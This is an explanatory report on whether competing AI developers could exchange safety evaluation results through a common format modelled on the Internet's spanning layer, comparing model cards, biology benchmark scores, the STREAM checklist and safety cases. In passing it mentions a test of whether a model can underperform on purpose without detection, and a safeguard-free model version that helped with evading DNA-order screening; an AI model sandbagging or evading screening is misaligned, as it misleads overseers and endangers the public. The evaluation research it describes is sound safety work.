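# Could competing AI developers exchange safety evaluation results through a common reporting layer like the Internet's?

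## What a spanning layer is and how the Internet uses one

A common reporting layer for AI safety would be an agreed format in which AI developers publish their safety test results and incident reports. Each developer now runs its tests with its own software, much of it private, and describes the results in its own way. Under the proposal, developers would keep their separate, private software and convert their own logs into the common format. The Internet is a precedent because it connected networks of incompatible design while each continued to work internally as before.

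The spanning layer is the part of the Internet that lets separately built computers work together, an ability called interoperation. The term comes from David Clark's *Interoperation, Open Interfaces, and Protocol Architecture* (1997), a US National Research Council white paper. Clark, a computer scientist at MIT and one of the Internet's early architects, wanted to explain why machines interoperate, not just test whether they do, because knowing the reason helps predict where else interoperation will succeed and for how long.

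Engineers divide network software into layers, each of which relies on the service of the layer beneath it, and they call the rules for a layer a protocol. Two computers that exchange mail must follow the same mail protocol, but below a certain layer their protocols can differ. Clark calls that layer a spanning layer. Everyone follows common standards at that layer and above, and translation bridges the differences below it.

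### One e-mail across two networks

Clark's example is a piece of mail sent from a computer on an Ethernet to a computer on a token ring, a rival design for office networks. On the Ethernets of the time, all machines shared a cable. Each machine listened until the cable was quiet, then transmitted, and tried again after a random wait if another had started at the same time. On a token ring, a small message called the token circulated from machine to machine, and a machine could transmit only after taking it. The two designs also formatted data on the wire differently, so a machine built for one could not simply plug into the other.

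Suppose Ana, on the Ethernet, emails Ben, on the token ring, and a single router (a computer that relays data between networks) sits between them. Most real mail makes three trips because it passes through a mail server at each end, as Clark (2017) explains in *Designs for an Internet*. The steps below leave out the servers.

1. Ana's mail program writes the message in a standard layout called RFC 822, which fixes how to mark the sender, the recipient and the text. Ben's program expects the same layout.
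2. Software on both machines follows the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), the rules for handing a message from one machine to another.
3. Software for the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) cuts the message into numbered pieces. The numbers allow Ben's computer to put the pieces in order and Ana's computer to resend any that go missing.
4. Software for the Internet Protocol (IP) puts each piece into a packet, with a header that gives the IP addresses of Ana's computer and Ben's.
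5. The Ethernet driver on Ana's computer wraps the packet in a frame, the unit that an Ethernet carries. The frame has a header of its own with Ethernet addresses, and the destination it gives is the router, since Ben's computer is not on this cable.
6. The router removes the Ethernet header, reads Ben's IP address and looks up which of its networks leads there. It wraps the same packet in a token ring frame addressed to Ben's machine, waits for the token and transmits.
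7. Ben's computer removes the headers in reverse order, and his mail program receives the message as Ana's program wrote it.

This wrapping adds a modest amount of data to each packet. A textbook chapter, *An Overview of Networks*, gives typical header sizes of 14 bytes for Ethernet and 20 each for IP and TCP, or about a tenth of the total when a packet carries 512 bytes of data.

Steps 1 to 4 are the agreed part, and the translation happens in steps 5 and 6. *A TCP/IP Tutorial* (Socolofsky and Kale, 1991) shows this division by listing a packet's addresses on each side of a router. The IP addresses stay the same, but both local addresses change. Before the router, the source is the sender and the destination is the router. After it, the source is the router and the destination is the recipient.

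Translation requires matching IP addresses to local addresses as well as swapping one header for another. A network manager assigns a computer's IP address according to where the computer is, while the manufacturer of the network card sets its Ethernet address, so no formula converts one into the other. Instead, each computer keeps a table of matching pairs. When a pair is missing, the computer broadcasts a request for the owner of the IP address to reply with its local address, then adds the answer to the table.

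Networks also differ in the largest packet they can carry. *A Standard for the Transmission of IP Datagrams over IEEE 802 Networks* (Postel and Reynolds, 1988) gives the maximum IP packet size as 1,500 bytes on an Ethernet and 4,464 bytes on a token ring running at 4 megabits per second, though some token ring equipment of the time could handle only 2,002. A long packet from Ben may therefore be too big for Ana's network, so the router has to be able to split it.

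Some features of the lower networks are lost when those networks carry IP. Token ring could send urgent traffic first, and IP packets had a marking for precedence, but Postel and Reynolds told implementers not to connect the two and to send every IP packet at token ring's default priority. They accepted in their introduction that compatibility might mean leaving some of a network's capabilities unused.

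IP can run over such different networks because it requires very little of them. The National Research Council's *Realizing the Information Future* (1994), a report on a future national network for the United States, reduces IP to essentially two features, the pair of addresses in each packet and "best effort" delivery. Best effort means that the network will try to deliver the packet but guarantees nothing about speed, order or loss. Clark points out in his later book that almost any technology can meet such a vague guarantee, but a designer may find that some applications need a stronger one.

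To be a spanning layer, a layer has to work over alternative technologies beneath it, however widely it is used. Nearly every application in the 1990s used TCP, but Clark does not consider it a spanning layer because its definition ties it to IP and it cannot run over anything else.

### The hourglass and its arithmetic

The National Research Council drew the arrangement as an hourglass. The wide top holds applications such as mail, video and file transfer, and the wide bottom holds the network technologies. The narrow waist is a single layer, which the Council called the bearer service. In the Internet, this layer is IP. People who write applications and people who build new kinds of networks need to know only this layer, and can ignore what is on the other side of it. According to Socolofsky and Kale, someone who invents a new physical network has to write only one new driver to connect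 it to IP, and existing applications then run over it unchanged.

Clark calculates that N applications and M technologies need N × M adaptations without a common layer, because every application must be adapted to every technology. With a common layer, they need N + M, because each application and each technology is adapted only once, to the layer.

The same arithmetic applies to safety results. Suppose there are six AI developers and five kinds of reader, say regulators, business customers, outside researchers, insurers and other developers. If each developer reports in its own form, each kind of reader has to adapt to six forms, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 adaptations. With a common form, the developers write six translators and the readers need five reading tools, which makes 11. The gap widens as more parties join, since a seventh developer adds five adaptations without a common form and one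 with it. With only two developers and two kinds of reader there is no gap, because both approaches take four adaptations. The formula counts every adaptation equally, however much work it takes.

All of this depends on having one definition at the waist, which Clark calls the narrow point. He warns that competing definitions there would put the burden back on application writers, who in the extreme case might as well deal with each network directly. Suppose that, in the example above, there are two rival forms for safety results, each developer fills in one of them, and every kind of reader wants the results of all six developers. That takes six translators and ten reading tools, 16 in all. With five rival forms the total is 31, one more than with no common layer.

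A single definition that everyone uses is also hard to replace. When the National Research Council wrote its report, engineers were already planning a successor to the version of IP then in use. The change would require new software in every packet switch on the Internet and in millions of attached computers, and the Council expected it to take several years.

### Span, range of uses and symmetry

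The hourglass is one of several shapes. Clark compares spanning layers by the range of technologies they cover below, the range of applications they support above, and their symmetry, meaning how far the parties on either side of an interface can play the same roles.

American broadcast television had a wide span and a narrow range. Its signal standard, NTSC, worked over the air, through cable, by satellite and from video recorders, but carried only television. Clark pictures it as a funnel standing on its wide end. He contrasts it with Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), a telephone-industry technology that some of its developers hoped would one day serve every networking need. That would be a funnel standing on its narrow end, with many uses resting on one technology. Applications written directly for ATM might have drawn on more sophisticated services than IP offers, but universal adoption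 would have required replacing Ethernet, token ring and much of the telephone system. Clark expected that some later invention would then have replaced ATM.

Internet mail shows most clearly how a designer can gain reach by giving up services. Mail normally runs over TCP and IP, but SMTP is designed to work over any reliable stream of bytes. Machines called mail gateways can therefore pass messages between the Internet and networks that do not use IP, which makes mail a spanning layer in its own right. In the mid-1990s, by the figures Clark cites, IP access reached about 86 countries and Internet mail about 168. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Realizing the Information Future* helps to explain the difference. Fidonet, a volunteer network, operated in 84 countries and was the only affordable option in many poorer ones, and gateways allowed people in Kenya, Namibia and Ethiopia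 to correspond with colleagues elsewhere. These users had mail but no World Wide Web, file transfer or remote login. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *SMTP* (2025), a draft revision of the standard, still requires only a reliable, ordered stream of data underneath.

The mail example also shows that a system can have more than one narrow point. Mail and IP were both spanning layers at the same time, and mail usually ran on top of IP. Clark treats the hourglass's single waist as a simplification. In his view, any general approach to interoperation has a narrow point somewhere, and real systems tend to have several.

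Whether an interface is symmetric, with both sides able to do the same things, is mostly a business decision, though sometimes there is a technical reason for asymmetry. Clark recalls early protocols for reading files on a distant computer, which specified the software for offering files separately from the software for using them. Vendors could sell the software for using files and charge extra for the software for offering them. He also notes that a company's private telephone exchange connects to the public telephone system but cannot join it as an equal, and he doubts that this was an oversight. On the Internet, networks do connect as equals, and IP does not distinguish between those who provide information and those who use it. But ordinary computers do not help work out routes, because the designers wanted to keep the computers' side simple. In a reporting layer for AI safety, one question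 of symmetry would be whether an outside tester can file a result on the same terms as the company that built the model.

### When interoperation counts as open

Clark asks which of the many standards in a stack need to be open, setting aside the dispute over how public and how free a standard must be to count as "open". He begins with the application, since that is what users care about. An application supports open interoperation if its own definition is open and so is every layer beneath it, down to an acceptable spanning layer. Internet text mail meets this test because RFC 822, SMTP, TCP and IP are all open standards, and IP is an acceptable spanning layer, so the layers below it don't need to be checked.

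It can stop there because proprietary technology below the spanning layer does no harm, provided that someone has built the translators that connect it. A company could keep the inner workings of its network secret, and mail sent across that network would still count as open. Clark looked to the market for evidence that the translators exist and work. For IP, he found it in the many companies that had succeeded by selling routers.

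The rule is strict above the spanning layer. An application that runs over TCP and IP fails the test if it depends on a proprietary service in between, even if the application's own definition is fully published. Clark thought such cases were uncommon. Applied to safety results, the test would let a developer keep its testing software private as long as a working translator converted the output into the common form, but readers' access to that form could not depend on one company's closed product.

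### Names and quality of service

A spanning layer nearly always needs a shared name space, an agreed system of addresses or numbers. Clark explains, "One cannot interoperate with something one cannot name or address." Some designs instead support several naming systems or translate among them, but he notes that these designs are often complex. His experience favoured a single global system at a low level. When mail is the spanning layer instead, the names are mailbox addresses, which engineers had designed less carefully than IP addresses and had fewer tools to manage. Problems with mail forwarding were well known.

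Somebody also has to run the name space. In 1991 the Network Information Center assigned network numbers for the whole Internet. Socolofsky and Kale advised even organisations with no plans to connect to get their numbers from it, because numbers they chose themselves could clash with those of other networks if they ever joined.

The other difficulty is quality of service, meaning how fast, steadily and reliably a network delivers data. Live video needs each packet to arrive within a predictable time, while e-mail can wait. The higher a spanning layer sits, the more software lies between it and the network, and the less it can control the service it receives. Clark's example is an IBM proposal for a layer on top of both TCP and SNA, IBM's own family of protocols. The layer would have covered a great many networks. But TCP and SNA both offered reliable delivery with no limit on delay, so applications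 running over them could not have obtained the prompt delivery that live audio and video need, even where the underlying network could supply it.

Software in higher layers can correct some network defects but not others. According to the National Research Council, the computers at the two ends can detect a lost packet and send it again, but they cannot undo a delay, so any limit on delay has to come from inside the network. Clark concludes that a general spanning layer belongs low in the stack, close to the technology. The drawback, as the figures for mail show, is that a higher layer can reach places that a lower one does not.

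Another drawback of running over networks that were not designed for the Internet is that faults are harder to handle. Clark reports that some people called the Internet a "hostile overlay" because it ran over telephone circuits and other systems whose operators could not see it or manage it with their existing tools. He accepts this drawback because independence from the underlying networks let the Internet spread over technologies whose designers had never planned for it.

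### Terms for the testing of AI models

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. This report concerns safety evaluations, such as a test of whether a model can break into a practice computer system. The harness is the software that runs the evaluation, giving the model its tasks and storing its responses. Elicitation is the testers' effort to draw out the model's full ability through better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts or further training. It can change the result a good deal, since a model that fails a task on one attempt may manage it within ten. The grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether each answer counts as a success. A model report, often called a "system card" or "model card", is the document a developer publishes with a model, and it is where most outsiders first see the results.

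## Taking stock of what developers now report about their safety tests

Each developer designs its own model reports, so a reader first has to work out which document covers what. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is one long web page that covers topics from jailbreaks to biology, with a log of later changes. Within three weeks of publishing it, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test because the original runs were misconfigured.

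Google DeepMind divides the material between documents. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is separate from the model card and covers severe risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some of the company's model cards are also incomplete on their own. Readers of the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* have to open the Gemini 3 Pro card to learn how the model was tested, and readers of the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card have to open the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the missing part.

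In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names and described both in one card. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology. Mythos 5 is the same model with those safeguards lifted, available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that Fable 5 redirects requests that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends, including those in virology and toxicology, to a different model, Opus 5. An outsider who ran a virology test on Fable 5 would therefore be measuring Opus 5 on every redirected question.

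xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has another layout again. It treats malicious use and loss of control as measures of safety, and puts CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under a separate heading for dual-use capabilities. Customers can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several working together, so a result needs to identify the mode as well as the model.

### Biology tests side by side

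Biology is convenient to compare because several developers use the same tests. OpenAI sorts models by two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human help.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran four tests at the High level, all on the practical know-how that laboratory work demands. These are the figures for three of them:

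| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score, refusals as failures | Score, refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

The fourth test, TroubleshootingBench, asks the model to find and fix errors in protocols written by experts. OpenAI counts three of the four results as above the threshold, all except ProtocolQA, and treats the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI also ran four tests of biological design for the Critical level, and the model did not reach the threshold on any of them.

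OpenAI based the thresholds on human experts' scores but calculated them in different ways. For virology, it used the score of a strong individual, roughly the 80th percentile among 36 virologists. It set the same kind of threshold for ProtocolQA, using 19 scientists with PhDs. The 80% threshold for tacit knowledge is a group score, which OpenAI calculated by treating the experts' most common response to each question as their answer.

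OpenAI's descriptions of these three tests do not state how many times the model attempted each question or which tools it had. The virology score is presumably an average over several runs, because each answer earns full credit or none and 55.78% of 322 questions is 179.6 questions. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports using three samples per question for a test of whether the model can underperform on purpose without detection. OpenAI mentions in general terms that it tried different prompts and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. A program can mark the two multiple-choice tests, but ProtocolQA requires written answers, and OpenAI's description does not identify the grader.

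How a tester treats refusals can decide whether a model passes a threshold. The percentages for the tacit knowledge test correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. If refusals count as failures, the score is 63%, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI also counts them as successes to get an upper bound on what the model could do, which gives 90%. A tester could instead drop the refused questions, for a score of 86% (38 of 44).

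SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that wrote the virology questions, leaves refused questions out of its scores. It is a third-party evaluator, meaning it tests models it did not develop, and it had access to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, from three weeks before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a virology score of about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. The 61% is not directly comparable with either of OpenAI's two figures for GPT-6 Astra. With refused questions excluded, OpenAI's figures give about 60%, while SecureBio's comparison implies about 58% for the same model.

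SecureBio also found that different versions of a model with the same name can produce very different results. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. A "railfree" version of the model, without biological safeguards of any kind, refused none.

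Anthropic has used a wider mix of methods. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers multiple-choice tests, longer virology tasks, sessions in which experts probed the model, and trials of whether people with access to it planned a bioweapon better than people without. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the degree of help from the model that its policy calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and released the model with the matching safeguards.

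Reports on three models from spring 2025 all included some form of SecureBio's virology test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports in detail in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, and the first three rows below are based on their comparison.

| Who reported, and on which model | Answer required | Comparison with experts | Repeats or uncertainty |
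|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 (April 2025) | One correct choice | Yes | No labelled confidence interval |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Every correct choice | Yes | No labelled confidence interval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | One correct choice | No | Confidence interval |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Every correct choice | 31%, a strong expert | Number of runs absent from the description |
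| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | Every correct choice | 21.6%, a typical expert | At least ten runs |

Even the name of the test varies. SecureBio calls it the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's September card lists it as "Multimodal troubleshooting virology", while OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from October, uses the name "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" for what appears to be the same test.

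### STREAM, a checklist for model reports

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is the closest thing to an agreed form for such results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its first version in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Seven of the eight authors came from the research groups GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford HAI, and one was independent. They consulted 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

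Version 1 applies only to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological risks. It leaves out trials with human participants and open-ended probing by experts, although the authors think it would be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test bears on, results that would rule it in or out, an example question and answer |
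| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions, how the marking scheme arose, who or what graded and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, safeguards active during the test, elicitation methods |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did and who they were, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
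| Interpretation of results | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would falsify it, forecasts, time allowed for interpretation, disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. McCaslin and colleagues also supply examples of good answers for each criterion and a three-page template for developers to fill in. To score a report on each criterion, a reader checks it against a list of minimum elements for partial credit and a longer list for full credit.

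Publishing some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer instead show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues state that a poor test can still get a high STREAM score if the developer describes it well. They also point out that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test that used private questions or a private version of the model, even with a very detailed report. STREAM specifies what a report should contain but not how software would store or exchange it.

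### How three reports scored in spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard, so none of the developers could have followed it. For most tests, two analysts scored every criterion separately, and then all three authors met to settle disagreements, taking a majority vote in a few cases. They sent their scores to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing. All three authors had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved some subjective judgement.

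The best-described test in the o3 report was ProtocolQA, which met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly. The same report's test on long-form biological risk questions met 8 of 22. No test in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published too little to score.

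The three developers mostly omitted different things, so they could have improved their reports a good deal just by copying competitors. Combining the best example of each item from the three reports would meet 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those fully. No report met the other seven, even partly. None included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what result would prove the conclusion wrong.

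Reed and colleagues use the virology test to show how much an omission can matter. OpenAI stated that it had used the version in which the model picks one correct answer, but not how that choice might affect the result. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the o3 report came out.

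Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models and left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They note that their comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

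In the Claude report, Anthropic only briefly described its private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning. Reed and colleagues suggest that one example question, with dangerous parts removed if necessary, would have been very informative without compromising the test.

### What later reports changed

OpenAI has since moved to the harder virology test. The GPT-6 Astra card also explains where each expert threshold comes from. OpenAI reported two biological design tests one last time while retiring them, to share what it had learned. It writes that further laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion, but does not specify what results would do so.

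OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate headings for tests that bear on the High threshold, tests that bear on the Critical threshold and "additional informational assessments". The distinction is useful because some of the new tests have no pass mark. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one, in which the research firm Sequitur had the model run several weeks of simulated laboratory work. OpenAI does not yet know what score would be cause for concern. Another, Bio-Probe, tests whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. A reporting form that required a threshold for every test could not include exploratory work like this.

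OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without guardrails. It withheld their findings as too risky to publish, but printed their overall verdict that the model showed weakness at inventing new biological threats. This comes close to the outside statement that McCaslin and colleagues recommend, but the experts were carrying out OpenAI's own exercise, and the verdict comes from the experts' internal report.

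Third-party evaluators are adopting a separate standard, AEF-1, for transparent independent assessments. SecureBio's full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review against it. A designer of a common layer would therefore start with at least two partly overlapping checklists, one for developers' reports and one for outside assessments.

Developers vary more than these reports suggest. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The risk assessment section covers tests for dangerous capabilities, the quality of elicitation, trials with human participants and several kinds of outside scrutiny. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

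The Index found that even the fuller safety policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds. It advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. It criticises xAI for publishing no data on AI research ability and for having no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

The grades are averages of expert opinion, not counts of the details each company disclosed. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, so a company may have received a low grade partly because it did not share tests it had run. Whether or not it ran such tests, a translator would have little published material from that company to work with.

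### Differences in format, method and claim

Reports differ in format when they present the same information differently. For example, two reports may use different names for the same virology test, or one may rely on a description of methods in an earlier model card. Translation can handle these differences. For test names, someone has to maintain a table of equivalents, like the one a computer keeps to match IP addresses with Ethernet addresses.

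Rewriting a result cannot remove a difference in how the tests were run. For example, o3 and o1 both scored 59% on the one-answer virology test, but on the every-answer test o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so a score on the first test is not enough to work out the score on the second. The two tests also had slightly different question sets. The only reliable way to get the other score is to run the other test. The same is true if a model was tested without a search tool, or was given one attempt when a competitor's model was given ten. A common form can make developers state these conditions, so that readers at least know the scores are not alike.

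Some differences in method can be translated when developers publish more of the raw data. From the counts of 38 correct, 16 refused and 6 wrong, any reader can calculate the tacit knowledge score under all three treatments of refusals, which is impossible from the figure of 90% alone. A router can swap one header for another because the packet inside stays whole, but a percentage no longer contains the counts needed to translate it.

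Developers also differ in what they conclude from a result. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High because most of its scores were above a threshold, while Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company has added Tracked Capability Levels to its Critical Capability Levels, and these call for assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Each scheme depends on the company's own view of who might misuse a model and how much help would be too much.

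Sometimes one company's claim has no counterpart at another. In cybersecurity, the July edition of Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran dozens of hacking challenges but had no formal threshold for them. The November edition (2025) includes an entry on Google DeepMind's two cyber levels, in which a model had reached neither level but had crossed an early-warning line for one.

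A translator can copy each company's label into a common form, along with its definition and the scores behind it. But converting "High" to "ASL-3" would be a new judgement about how dangerous a model is, and some person or institution would have to take responsibility for it. Internet routing requires no such judgement, because routers forward a packet the same way whether its contents are true or false.

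## Choosing where the common layer should sit

No translator can turn one company's "High" into another's "ASL-3", so a designer has to decide how much developers should share. At one extreme, they could agree only on the software that runs the tests. At the other, they could agree on how to argue that a model is safe. Between those extremes, they could share a record of results, a single measure or a scale of severity.

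### Five candidates

The table starts with the option closest to the tests and ends with the one closest to a decision about releasing a model.

| Candidate | What must be common | What can stay private | What it can span | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test software | The program that runs the tests | Questions, prompts, the model itself | Many models, but only tests written for that program | Whether a result holds up when someone repeats the test |
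| Result record | The fields and their definitions | The harness, raw logs and computers | Any harness that has a translator | Whether a model crossed a stated threshold under stated conditions |
| Single measure | One test and one way to calculate the score | All other testing | Any model that can take the test | Ranking models, or limiting that one quantity |
| Severity scale | The levels and the criteria for each | How testers found the failure | Findings of almost any kind | How quickly to respond and whom to tell |
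| Safety argument | The structure of the argument | Sensitive evidence, if a trusted reviewer sees it | Numbers, expert opinion, audits | Whether to release a model |

Inspect, a free toolkit from the British government's AI Security Institute, is an example of shared test software. According to the Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, it made Inspect public in May 2024, and a companion collection now has more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. The toolkit can also run software agents from rival developers, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, according to the Institute's guide.

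Even so, a developer with its own harness would have to rewrite its tests to run them on Inspect. Clark saw the same structure in ATM, with many uses resting on one technology. Sharing the software would not ensure shared methods either. According to the AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation, add-on packages can supply new elicitation and scoring techniques, so two developers could both use Inspect and still grade answers by different private rules.

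Inspect's log format may be easier to share than Inspect itself. Transluce's documentation page *Inspect* describes helpers that import Inspect's log files into Docent, a separate tool. If another harness could write files in the same format, its users could use Docent without running Inspect, and the format would become a shared result record. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more general record of this kind, with converters for Inspect and two other harnesses.

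A single measure, such as perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, would be simpler to read. Like the NTSC television signal, it could cover a great many systems but would serve one narrow purpose. A regulator could not use a perplexity ranking to determine whether any of the models could help someone make a pathogen. Even within biology, a single number would hide differences between test results, since GPT-6 Astra scored above OpenAI's threshold on three practical tests and below it on ProtocolQA.

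A severity scale could cover failures found in very different ways, from an automated attack to a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) that a user discovers by accident. It suits urgent decisions, such as whether to switch off a feature immediately. But someone has to judge each failure's severity, and the assigned level does not include the evidence for that judgement.

### Safety cases as a common form

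The highest candidate is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that it was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. They note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show what a shared form might look like for hacking. Theirs is an inability argument, meaning that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even with no safeguards. In outline, a developer would:

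1. Claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide the claim into known and novel kinds of attack.
2. List the most worrying known attacks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one of these, a person without technical skills uses the model to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
3. Choose tasks that stand in for the attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system.
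4. Set a threshold by estimating how people of different skill levels would do. For this attack, the model must not raise the unskilled person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. Run the tests and report the results, with evidence that the testers elicited the model's full ability.

The template also lists "defeaters", ways the argument could fail. For example, commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

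A form like this can take in almost any evidence, and it addresses the release decision directly. But two developers could follow the same outline with different attackers, tasks and thresholds, so a reader could compare the structure of their arguments but not their results. For the top-level claim, Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on risk because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one, and they leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument built on capability "red lines" and warns that the sketch may not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

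Developers could make their safety cases comparable by also agreeing on the attackers, tasks and thresholds. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards. Safety cases come from regulation that sets goals and lets each operator argue how it has met them, so a rigid form would remove the main reason for using them. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to rubber-stamp a decision.

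The other main criticism is that most safety cases for AI rely on tests of a finished model, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, with testing as only one step. This criticism is fair, but meeting it would make safety cases harder to use as a common layer. A case that covered all of development would need evidence about training methods and management decisions, which developers may guard at least as closely as their tests.

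### The Hourglass Theorem

Micah Beck, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, formalized the trade-off between how many underlying systems can support a common layer and how many uses that layer can serve. He drafted the argument in *On the Hourglass Model* (2016), and Communications of the ACM published a revised version in 2019.

Beck treats a layer as a specification, a formal list of what the layer guarantees. One specification is weaker than another if everything it guarantees follows logically from the other. The reasoning then goes as follows:

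1. Take any application that works on the weaker layer. It relies only on guarantees that the stronger layer also gives, so it would work on the stronger layer too.
2. Take any technology that can deliver the stronger layer. It already delivers everything in the weaker one, so it can support the weaker layer too.
3. The weaker layer therefore has no applications that the stronger one lacks, and the stronger layer has no supporting technologies that the weaker one lacks.

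In Beck's notation, post(S) is the set of possible applications of a specification S, and pre(S) is the set of technologies that could support it. If S₁ is weaker than S₂, then post(S₁) ⊆ post(S₂) and pre(S₁) ⊇ pre(S₂). *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) notes that a change in strength sometimes leaves the applications or the supporting technologies unchanged, so the sets can be equal.

Suppose developer A saves every answer its model gives, developer B saves only the numbers of correct, refused and wrong answers, and developer C saves only a percentage. A designer is considering three reporting forms, each requiring everything in the one before it.

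| The form requires | Who can fill it in | What readers can do |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage score | A, B and C | Look up the score |
| The score and the three counts | A and B | Also recalculate the score with refusals treated differently |
| The score, the counts and every answer | A | Also grade the answers again by another rule |

Each requirement added to the common layer lets readers use the results in another way, but it also excludes another developer. Developer C could start saving counts, but it could not recover them for tests it has already run.

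The theorem is less powerful than its name suggests. Its proof rests on an intuitive lemma that Beck only sketched in 2016 and stated without proof in 2019. The theorem gives the direction of the trade-off but not its size, and it can compare two layers only when one follows from the other. Severity levels and test scores do not follow from each other, so the theorem cannot rank all five candidates. It is more useful for comparing versions of the same candidate. For example, a safety case template that fixes only the outline is weaker than one that also fixes the tasks and thresholds, so more developers could complete it but fewer readers could draw comparisons from it.

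### Starting from the decisions

A weak layer is useless if it cannot support the applications people need. Beck therefore proposes choosing the necessary applications first, then looking for the weakest specification that supports all of them, which he calls minimally sufficient. In the example above, if regulators need to recalculate scores but not regrade answers, the form with counts is the right one. The bare percentage is too weak for them, and requiring every answer would exclude developer B unnecessarily.

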